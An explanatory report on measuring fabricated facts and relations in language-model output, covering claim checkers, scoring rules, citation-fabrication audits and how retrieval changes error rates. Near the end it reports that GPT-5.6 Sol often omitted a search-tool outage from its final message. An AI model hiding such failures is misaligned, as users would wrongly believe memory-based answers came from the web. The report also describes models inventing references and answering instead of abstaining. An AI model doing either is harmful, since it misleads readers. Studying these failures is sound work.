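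Software reliably splits encyclopedic text into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its researchers inspected 410 extracted claims and found that only one misstated the original text, though 13 made no sense on their own.

Explanations and arguments are harder to split into separate claims. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE, an earlier checker based on Google searches, had extracted from answers to real users' questions. About 13% were incomplete, half of them because they left out a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but the extracted claim mentioned only the drop. The extracted claims also omitted an average of 1.24 links of time or cause per answer. VeriFact adds a step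 in which three models look for such gaps and a model then fills them, which reduced missing links by 37%.

A model can fabricate a causal link as easily as a birthplace, so it matters when a check misses the links between claims. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes a test for this problem that uses altered summaries of books and television episodes, in which each claim is still correct but the story as a whole is false. A method that judges every claim separately cannot penalize these summaries.

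*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) breaks a response into triples and checks each one. In the paper's tests, this agreed with human verdicts on whole responses better than judging each response as a whole did, by about 10 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed errors and false alarms. Checking short phrases worked less well than checking whole sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped. But a triple has no place for a date or a condition, so (Trump, president of, US) can't show that the relation was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

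### How well automatic verdicts match human ones

FActScore labels each relevant claim as supported or not supported. RefChecker and VeriFact use three labels, for claims that the evidence supports, contradicts, or leaves undecided.

Min and colleagues report that their automatic score came within 2 points of the human score for each of three chatbots. However, the best configuration differed between chatbots, and other configurations that also looked up evidence were up to 17 points off. The 2-point gap is also between average scores, so it doesn't show how accurate the individual verdicts were. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but its averages were often worse because it mostly erred in one direction, by marking unsupported claims as "supported".

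RefChecker's hallucination rates for individual responses followed human ratings more closely than FActScore's did. When models had answered from memory, the correlation was 0.84 for the best version of RefChecker and 0.43 for FActScore. When they had answered from retrieved web pages, which are longer and messier to check against, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.33. On single triples, the best judge agreed with the human label 81% of the time, GPT-4 75% and Claude 2 52%, while two people agreed with each other 95% of the time. Claude 2 tended to mark a claim as contradicted when the reference didn't address it, because it relied on its own knowledge.

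Later work has tried to make checking faster and more accurate. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that claim-by-claim methods can take more than 100 seconds per response, so they trained one small model to extract and judge all the claims together. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) split a sentence only when necessary. Their software maps which entities the sentence links. If the map is compact and connected, a model judges the sentence whole. Otherwise, the model judges each link separately. If the evidence leaves one of these links undecided, the model writes a more specific claim and searches again.

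Balanced accuracy averages the success rate over the possible verdicts, so a common verdict can't dominate. By this measure, ElementCheck and VeriScore, a 2024 method, both scored 0.74 with two verdicts, where guessing gives 0.50. With three verdicts, ElementCheck scored 0.57 and VeriScore 0.52, against 0.33 for guessing. Telling a false claim from an undecided one is therefore still hard for these programs.

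The measured hallucination rate can vary several-fold depending on the judge. People judged about 20% of the sentences in this test unsupported. The last column below shows the rate each judge would give, calculated from its two error rates.

| Judge | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences rejected | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one search | 16% | 5% | 8% |
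| GPT-4o-mini, with repeat searches | 52% | 11% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1, with repeat searches | 71% | 25% | 34% |

GPT-4o-mini with one search judged about 79% of the sentences correctly, whereas approving every sentence would have been right about 80% of the time. It did worse with more evidence, catching only 11% of the unsupported sentences when given 20 search results instead of 10. With repeat searches, its estimate of the error rate was almost exactly right, but only because its false alarms roughly offset the half of the unsupported sentences that it missed. An accurate overall rate can therefore hide poor verdicts on single relations. Measured against the human labels, some of which may be wrong, GPT-5.1 caught the most errors but also overestimated the error rate the most.

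### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no trace of a relation, the relation may be false. It may also be true but unrecorded, too private for public sources, or too new to have reached them.

Checking a stated relation can be hard. For example, Perplexity AI, a chatbot with web search, listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the film actress Julia Faye's notable films. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. Min and colleagues counted the claim as an error because a notable role should appear on at least one of the pages. For about a quarter of the 30 unsupported claims they examined, they could establish the error only by reading a whole page, and often by noticing what was missing.

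In another case the annotators were wrong. Perplexity generated the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, and Wikipedia confirms this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's. A checker that looks up only the subject of a relation, and not the object, will miss some true relations.

Relations from a person's private life are even harder to check. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) shows a database entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham that was drawn from a model. Most of it is correct, including his birth in Panama, but the spouse is made up. For a less public person, a search might not distinguish an invented spouse from a real one whom no website names.

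Databases of facts have large gaps too. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) checked 1,000 entities that GPT-5.1 had named and found that 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. Web searches confirmed that 90.5% of the missing entities were real, so absence from Wikidata did not prove that the model had invented them. Relations are probably recorded even less completely than entities, because an entity's entry can leave out most of its relations.

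Under the closed-world assumption, a relation missing from the reference is counted as false. *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) applies this assumption to 2,000 facts from ChatGPT, counting any without online evidence as wrong. Under the open-world assumption, a missing relation stays undecided until evidence confirms or refutes it.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each state 100 relations:

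| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 75 |
| Contradicted | 10 | 20 |
| Nothing found | 20 | 5 |
| Error rate if missing links count as false | 30% | 25% |
| Error rate if missing links stay open | 10% | 20% |

Model B looks better under the first rule and worse under the second. If editors later added 15 of Model A's missing links to the database, its closed-world rate would drop from 30% to 15%, even though the model had not changed. Reporting all three shares is safer. If the verdicts are right, the true share of false relations for Model A lies between 10% and 30%, and checking a sample of the undecided claims by hand could narrow that range.

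A claim that a checker can neither confirm nor refute may still be fabricated, because fabrication includes stating a relation without evidence. But the claim's absence from the checker's reference doesn't prove fabrication, since the model may have gotten the fact from a source that the checker didn't search.

### Measuring with a knowledge graph: KGHaluBench

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by starting from links that Wikidata contains. Its software picks a random entity and three of its recorded relations, favoring less common types of entity so that people don't dominate. It then asks a model for an overview of about 200 words that must include those details. For the actor Robin Williams, they might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The software also instructs the model to say that it can't answer if it lacks enough information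 about the entity.

The checking has two stages. The software sets refusals aside and compares each remaining answer with the entity's description on Wikipedia, by overall meaning (70% of the score) and shared words (30%). If the match is too weak, it concludes that the model did not know what the entity was. Only answers that pass go on to the second stage, in which other models look for the three recorded facts. This gives two rates:

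breadth rate = answers that don't match the entity / all answers except refusals

depth rate = facts that are wrong or missing / facts the model could have got right

Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, the newest from August 2025, with ten rounds of 150 questions each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Declined to answer | Breadth rate | Depth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
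| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 60% | 52% |

The breadth rate averaged 55% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 12% for the larger commercial ones. The depth rate fell less, from about 52% to 27%. The larger models usually got the general subject right but still got details wrong. About 40% of their checked answers had exactly one wrong or missing fact out of three, which is easy to overlook in an otherwise sound paragraph.

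The depth rate treats a fact that the model left out the same as one it got wrong, so it doesn't measure fabrication alone. Because the test starts from recorded links, it never has to judge a link that is missing from the record, but it also checks only the three facts requested. If an answer gives Robin Williams's birthplace correctly and invents an award, the invented award goes unnoticed.

The two rates are also not independent. The first stage agreed with human judges 78% of the time and the second 88%. Robertson and colleagues made the first stage lenient so that it would rarely reject a good answer. As a result, roughly a third of the answers it passed in the human comparison were about something else. The second stage then counts most of the details in those answers as wrong, so failures to recognise an entity end up in the depth rate.

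### Relations that no single document states

Checking some relations requires combining several documents. To check that a film's director was born in Lyon, a program may need one page that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. If the program gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 81% of the time.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system for such questions. It searches in several rounds and keeps everything it finds as evidence. A model labels sample claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and the system uses these labels to set a cut-off. From then on, it filters the claims in new answers by a score alone:

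R(c) = the highest value, over all documents d, of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)

Here x is the question, c is the claim, and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Negative products count as zero. The evidence comes from every round, but the score depends only on the best document. A claim that follows only from two documents together may not closely resemble either one.

Checking a claim by its similarity to a source can also favor a false relation. Perplexity named James II as the grandfather of the British politician William Waldegrave. Min and colleagues traced this error to a Wikipedia sentence about an earlier James Waldegrave, "whose grandfather was James II". The claim and the sentence share nearly all their words but are about different men.

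Scientific hypotheses are an extreme case because no document states the link yet. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much. No paper had connected the two, but some had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that the blood of people with Raynaud's tends to be unusually viscous. A small clinical trial later found a benefit for some patients.

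If a language model had stated in 1986 that fish oil treats Raynaud's, a checker would have found no record of the treatment, just as it would have found none for a treatment the model had made up. A closed-world rule would have marked both claims false, while an open-world rule would have left both undecided. Most possible pairs of a substance and a disease are not treatments, so an untested link with no evidence for it is probably false, but it has not been refuted.

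A checker can still examine the parts of a hypothesis before anyone tests the whole. It can check that the substance and the disease exist, and that papers support each intermediate step, such as the effect on viscosity. It can also check whether the model presented the link as a proposal or as an established fact. Swanson's idea would have passed the first two checks, while an invented treatment would probably fail the second. But a fabricated link can rest on steps that are individually true, in which case only an experiment can distinguish it from a discovery.

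## What do invented citations show about how common the problem is?

The largest counts of fabricated relations come from the reference lists of scientific papers. Each reference contains several relations: who wrote a work, where it appeared and in which year. Catalogues of scholarly work are far more complete than databases of people or firms. If a title is missing from every catalogue, that is strong evidence, though not proof, that the work doesn't exist.

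*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) analyzes one AI-generated reference, which credits three psychologists with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" in the 2022 volume of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The psychologists and the journal are real, but the paper does not exist. The first psychologist listed has published on such interventions, the other two have published with the first, and the page numbers are plausible for that volume.

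A reference can also link real things wrongly. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one that pairs the title and venue of a real publication with prominent researchers who did not write it. Someone who looked up only the title would miss the error. Even someone who checked every detail of a reference would miss that a real work was cited for a claim it does not contain.

Wrong details may be more common than invented works. Naddaf and Quill report an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were invented. Of the rest, 45% (about 36% of the total) pointed to real publications but contained errors, often a wrong DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). Counting only non-existent works would therefore have missed most of the faulty references.

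### A count across 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four sources hold mainly preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds journal articles.

| Archive | Main fields | Papers checked | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
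|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe how they looked for each title:

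1. They searched two large open catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic material, and extracted titles again where software had misread them. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They searched Google Scholar for the remainder. They accepted a title if Google Scholar listed the work itself or if at least three other works cited it. One citation was not enough, because it might come from the very paper that contained the invention.

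Some references remained unmatched even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, for instance because a catalogue lacked the work. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as the method's normal error and count only the increase:

U = α + ε_t + γ_v + random error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 otherwise. α is a constant, and γ_v accounts for works from some venues being harder to find. ε_t is the change in the unmatched rate between November 2022 and month t, and serves as the estimated share of invented references. Multiplying it by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of invented references.

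Suppose that 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% in a later month. The estimated share of invented references in the later month would be 0.4%, or about four in seven of the unmatched ones, but the method could not identify which ones were invented.

The estimates assume that the normal error rate would have stayed the same without language models. If papers began to cite more obscure works after 2022, the method would count some of those as inventions. Eight students checked for this by searching the web for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the share that did not exist broadly agreed with the estimates. The method also misses some fabrications, since it accepts a real title with the wrong authors and leaves out the 18% of references that have no title. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider their figures a probable lower bound.

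Their total for 2025 is 146,932 invented references. The data end in August, so this figure includes a projection for the rest of the year that assumes exponential growth. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they must have scaled up from the 10% sample.

### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that invented citations were spread widely across papers, rather than concentrated among a few careless authors with mostly invented reference lists. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. The pattern was weaker on SSRN, where the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to cite works that don't exist.

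Some of the author names in the invented references are made up too. In the arXiv data, they were 22% less likely than names in comparable real references to match an existing researcher. Those that did match belonged to unusually prominent people, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations. This would be expected if a model fills in names it strongly associates with the topic. But the real references in the same papers were also biased toward prominent authors.

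Journals seldom remove invented references from the papers they accept. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. That figure excludes preprints that journals rejected. According to the head of a company that screens references for publishers, quoted by Naddaf and Quill, submissions contain about ten times as many suspect references as published papers. Both findings can be true if journals reject many of the worst papers but rarely correct the reference lists of the papers they accept.

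### Why another audit found far fewer

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) examined the same archive of journal articles, PubMed Central, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They compared each reference that carried a number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, with the record for that number. Software and a language model then set aside mismatches caused by formatting slips or abbreviated titles. If a remaining title did not appear in any of four databases, including Google Scholar, they classed the reference as fabricated.

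One study found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Both audits show a steep rise in invented citations, but they differ widely on the share of references that are invented. Topaz and colleagues' total works out to 0.004% of references, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for the same archive, or one in 370, which is about 65 times as high.

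Part of the gap exists because the two figures cover different periods. The 0.004% average includes 2023, when fabrications were rare, while the 0.27% is for August 2025 alone. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At their average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013%, which still leaves a twentyfold gap.

Differences in method explain much of the remaining gap between the estimates. Topaz and colleagues checked references individually and counted only those that failed every check, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess without having to prove that any particular reference was invented. The first method misses invented references that a filter wrongly excludes, and the second can include real works that became harder to find. Three reviewers examined 500 entries from the *Lancet* audit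 and found that 91% of the references classified as fabricated really were. Topaz and colleagues did not measure what share of all fabrications they had caught.

The requirement for a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of the references, probably matters a great deal too. A work that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried a false number or another paper's. In a comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a reader argues that publishers' software often attaches these numbers by mistake, and that the most blatant inventions were therefore probably excluded. If so, 4,046 is a well-supported minimum but a poor estimate of the total.

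Neither audit establishes that a language model wrote each invented reference, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) points out. People also invent references, and "paper mills" sell fabricated papers. But the circumstantial evidence for language models is fairly strong. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

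The timing fits less well, because the steep rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper to explain the delay. But invented references also rose most steeply from mid-2024 on arXiv, where preprints don't wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest another cause, the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that compile citations automatically.

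### Counting papers instead of references

Naddaf and Quill worked with a screening company that ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. They extrapolate that more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications do so. The sample may well contain more such papers, since they checked only the top 100.

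*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examines papers accepted by leading computer science conferences. It counts both works that don't exist and real works with substantially wrong author lists, so its figure includes some false links between real entities.

| Study | Papers from 2025 | What makes a paper count | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical journals | One fabricated reference that carries a PubMed number | 0.2% |
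| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all fields | One reference to a work that did not seem to exist | At least 1.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences | Two references with no such work or largely wrong authors | About 5% |

Computer scientists may simply use language models more than doctors do, but the different definitions and methods prevent a clean comparison.

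Automatic checkers also make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. Russinovich and colleagues' RefChecker (unrelated to the triple-checking tool of the same name) caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. Another program flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. Russinovich and colleagues report far lower rates of invented citations than such false alarms would produce, because they excluded minor discrepancies, such as a wrong year, and searched the web again for doubtful cases.

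Invented citations also reach the courts. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the number of court decisions dealing with AI fabrications has since passed 2,000 worldwide, citing a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Most involve people who represent themselves. Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database tracks decisions. It therefore misses fabrications that no court noticed and can't show what share of filings contain them.

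### Ten models asked for references

Published papers show only the invented citations that remain after authors and editors have had a chance to check. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) examines citations taken directly from models. It covers 69,557 citations from ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software compared each citation with three catalogues and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the score for the title and 20% each for authors and year. Citations that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated.

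By that rule, 42% of the citations were hallucinated, with rates ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates overstate how often the models invented citations. More than half of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79, and a model with web search checked 75 of these and found that 71 were real. If all citations in that range count as real, the overall rate falls to 17%, with individual models ranging from 9% to 24%. Naser left out the largest models and those with web search, so the figures don't describe the strongest systems.

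Some prompts asked the models to recall papers, while others gave them a list to choose from. When the models had to recall papers, 55% of their citations for influential older work and 74% for recent work were hallucinated under the strict rule. Both figures are above the overall 42%, so the supplied lists must have lowered the average. Models would be expected to do better on influential older papers, which appear more often in training text, but the theory that ties invention to rarely repeated facts doesn't explain why they get so many of these wrong.

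The models Naser tested produced no citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that told them not to cite specific papers, authors or references. He concludes that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic", but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. To find out whether models cite spontaneously, he would have needed to ask the same questions without mentioning citations.

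Even a perfect control would not support the conclusion. The request determines whether a model writes a reference, not whether the reference is real, since the same requests produced both real and invented ones. The wording probably does affect how often models invent references. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, which makes a model that can recall only three less likely to stop there. As with the questions about made-up entities, the tendency to invent comes from training, and the prompt affects how often it appears.

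Naser's more useful finding is that titles produced by several models are more likely to be real. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. Models learn real papers from overlapping texts, so they tend to name the same ones, while their inventions are likely to differ. Repeating a prompt to a single model showed a similar pattern. Citations that appeared in only one of three runs were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice.

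The supplied lists may explain some of this. If the agreement figures include them, models sometimes agreed only because they were choosing from the same list. The filter also discards real but obscure works that only one model cites, which may be the ones a researcher needs.

### From references to other relations

The share of invented references in published papers is not a model's error rate. It depends roughly on three things:

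published rate ≈ (share of references that come from a model) × (share of those that are inventions) × (share of inventions that nobody catches)

If models supplied 10% of references, invented 20% of those, and authors and editors missed a fifth of the invented ones, the published rate would be 0.4%, close to the estimate for arXiv. The published rate would be the same if models supplied 40% of references and invented 5% of those. The rise since 2024 therefore doesn't show that models have become less reliable. Under Naser's strict rule, the rate fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

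Zhao and colleagues think the problem is likely to be worse in government reports, clinical records and journalism, where no comparable catalogue exists and checking is harder. It is plausible that a larger share of errors goes uncaught there, but they measured only references. How often a model makes an error in the first place depends on the relation. References are hard because they require an exact title, a list of names and a year, and most papers are obscure. Naming the head of a small firm is similarly hard, but naming the capital of France is much easier.

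Agreement between models is also probably less useful for other relations. Two models are unlikely to invent the same paper title, but both may have learned from similar texts to associate Obama with Chicago. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, agreement among repeated answers from a single model was likewise a poor guide to errors that came from a strong association.

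## Do documents and web search reduce fabricated relations?

A model that answers from its weights alone has no source for facts it never learned, so developers often connect it to a collection of documents or a search engine. This reduces fabrication on most tests, though by very different amounts, but in one medical experiment it increased fabrication.

### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation usually works as follows:

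1. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. It does the same with the question and ranks the passages by how similar their numbers are to the question's. Some systems use keywords or a web search engine instead.
3. It places the top few passages in the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as it would without them.

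*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) expresses this as a product:

p(answer | question) = p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor depends on the search. The second is the model's usual product of token probabilities, with the passage added to the text before each token. The passage can change those probabilities greatly, but nothing restricts the answer to what the passage states.

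Suppose the search finds a passage containing the answer for 80% of questions. The model errs on 5% of those questions and on 60% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, and three quarters of the errors come from the 20% of questions where the search failed. Even if the model made no errors when the search succeeded, the overall rate would still be 12%.

### Where a false relation can still enter

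The search may return the wrong document, such as a page about a different person with the same name. It may also return a page that is on topic but lacks the answer. For example, a page about a small firm can describe its products at length without naming its chief executive, and a search engine will still rank it highly.

A strong learned association can override a correct document in the prompt, much as GPT-4o answered the familiar version of the Schrödinger's cat question instead of the one it was asked. For example, a model given a passage that lists Honolulu as Obama's birthplace may still answer Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city.

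A model can also connect two documents with a link that appears in neither. For example, Llama 2 merged two men called Dick Hanley into one biography.

Finally, the model can credit a claim to the wrong source. Research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, have more chances to do this. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one component makes a plan and others search and write one-page notes. The component that writes the report works from the plan, the notes and a numbered list of web addresses. An error in a note can therefore reach the report with a working link attached. Each note also numbers its own sources, so "source 3" can mean different pages in different notes.

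### The same model with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. The team wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a second model ask follow-up questions. They told the models being tested to cite a source for every factual claim. For every subject except programming, software then split the answers into claims and fetched the full text of the sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim.

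| Model | Without search | With search | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% | 29% |

These questions are hard. Half of the research questions, for example, come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Having to cite references also puts a model without search at a disadvantage, because it must recall them exactly from memory. So some of the improvement comes simply from finding references that exist.

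Search did much less to make the sources support the claims. In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, so checking only the reference would not have revealed the error.

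Search comes close to solving the problem for short questions with one well-documented answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 Thinking with web search, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong. A model can often copy such an answer from a single page, whereas a long answer about case law requires it to select, combine and paraphrase material.

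Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google's FACTS benchmark scores models separately on questions they must answer from memory and questions they can search for. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The gap between the best and worst of the three shrinks from 46 points to 11 with search, so how much a model has memorized apparently matters less when it can search. But the two parts use different questions, so the rise in each model's score doesn't measure the effect of search. The accuracy scores also don't show how many of the remaining responses were errors and how many were abstentions.

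Developers' own figures for newer models don't isolate the effect of grounding either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol on a factuality test that uses conversations in which users had reported an error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on a test of factual knowledge without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

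Error rates differ between models even when all of them can search. In an older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o.

### When retrieval adds fabrications

*When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) describes a program that wrote reports on 100 chest X-ray studies under three conditions: with the image alone, with the image and relevant retrieved findings, and with the image and deliberately mismatched findings. A finding counted as hallucinated if the reference report did not support it. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1.

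| Condition | Hallucination rate | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 32% | 0.20 |
| Relevant findings added | 80% | 0.40 |
| Mismatched findings added | 98% | 0.04 |

Relevant findings doubled the reports' F1 score but also raised the hallucination rate from 32% to 80%. Both can happen because the program copied nearly everything it received. In 55 of the 100 cases, this added a real finding that the program had missed when it used only the image. But for one patient whose reference report listed no disease, the program correctly found none from the image alone, then added a lung lesion that appeared only in the retrieved text. When given the mismatched text for the same patient, it added six unsupported findings.

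The result probably applies more to retrieving similar cases than to looking up facts. A page about Honolulu can show where Obama was born. Findings from similar cases can suggest what to look for in a patient's X-ray, but they aren't evidence about that patient.

### When the answer is not in the documents

A model may abstain from answering less often when it has documents. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Retrieval improved performance overall but made the models abstain less often. When the text was insufficient, they frequently hallucinated instead of abstaining. Even when it was sufficient, they usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

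One possible reason is that a relevant passage makes an unfamiliar subject look familiar. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, signs of familiarity switch off a default refusal, and a page of details about an obscure firm might have a similar effect. This is a guess, since the experiments on that refusal did not involve retrieved documents.

Some newer models do well on a simple version of the problem. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026), a test from a commercial analyst's website, measured how often models avoided making up a figure that a long document did not contain. Over 204 questions, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score is not directly comparable. Noticing that one document lacks a figure is easier than deciding whether several partly relevant pages together answer a question.

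A document can also contain a false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions, with five passages for each. The models had to state whether they were answering or abstaining. Replacing two of the five good passages with similar-looking ones that lacked the answer only slightly reduced the share of attempted answers that exactly matched the reference, from 56.9% to 54.9%.

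In the misleading condition, the researchers changed the correct answer in one passage to a plausible wrong one and added four passages that contained no answer. The models should have abstained, but instructing them to do so failed. This standard is demanding because no other passage contradicts the altered one, so a model could detect the error only from its own knowledge. It also conflicts with the remedy for learned associations, because a model that always trusts documents over its memory will accept not only Honolulu but also any false birthplace a page supplies.

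Sometimes a model has no documents to use because its search tool has stopped working. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a search and made the tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave the outage out of its final message. A user who isn't told about the outage may believe that an answer from the model's memory came from the web.

### Medical codes that exist but are wrong

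SNOMED CT is a large catalogue of medical concepts, each with its own numerical code. Because software can look up any code, researchers can test separately whether a model invents an entity and whether it links a real one correctly. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three models to match phrases in hospital discharge summaries to these codes. Each match can be written as the triple (phrase in the note, refers to, SNOMED concept).

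The study compared several set-ups. In the "mention" setting, the model listed the medical phrases in a note and wrote a code for each from memory. In the retrieval setting, it listed the phrases without codes. Software then compared each phrase with the official names of SNOMED concepts and returned the five most similar, and the model chose one of them. If none fitted, it was told to enter a row of zeros.

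Across the settings without retrieval, between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. With retrieval, GPT-5.2 produced no such codes and the two Claude models produced one each. The table compares the mention setting with retrieval.

| Model | Codes that do not exist | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% → 0% | 72% → 16% | 5% → 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% → 0.003% | 68% → 20% | 9% → 15% |
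| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% → 0.003% | 72% → 20% | 5% → 14% |

Precision, the share of a model's outputs that match the reference, fell by more than two thirds for every model. Choosing from a list of real codes almost eliminated invented codes but did not make the links correct.

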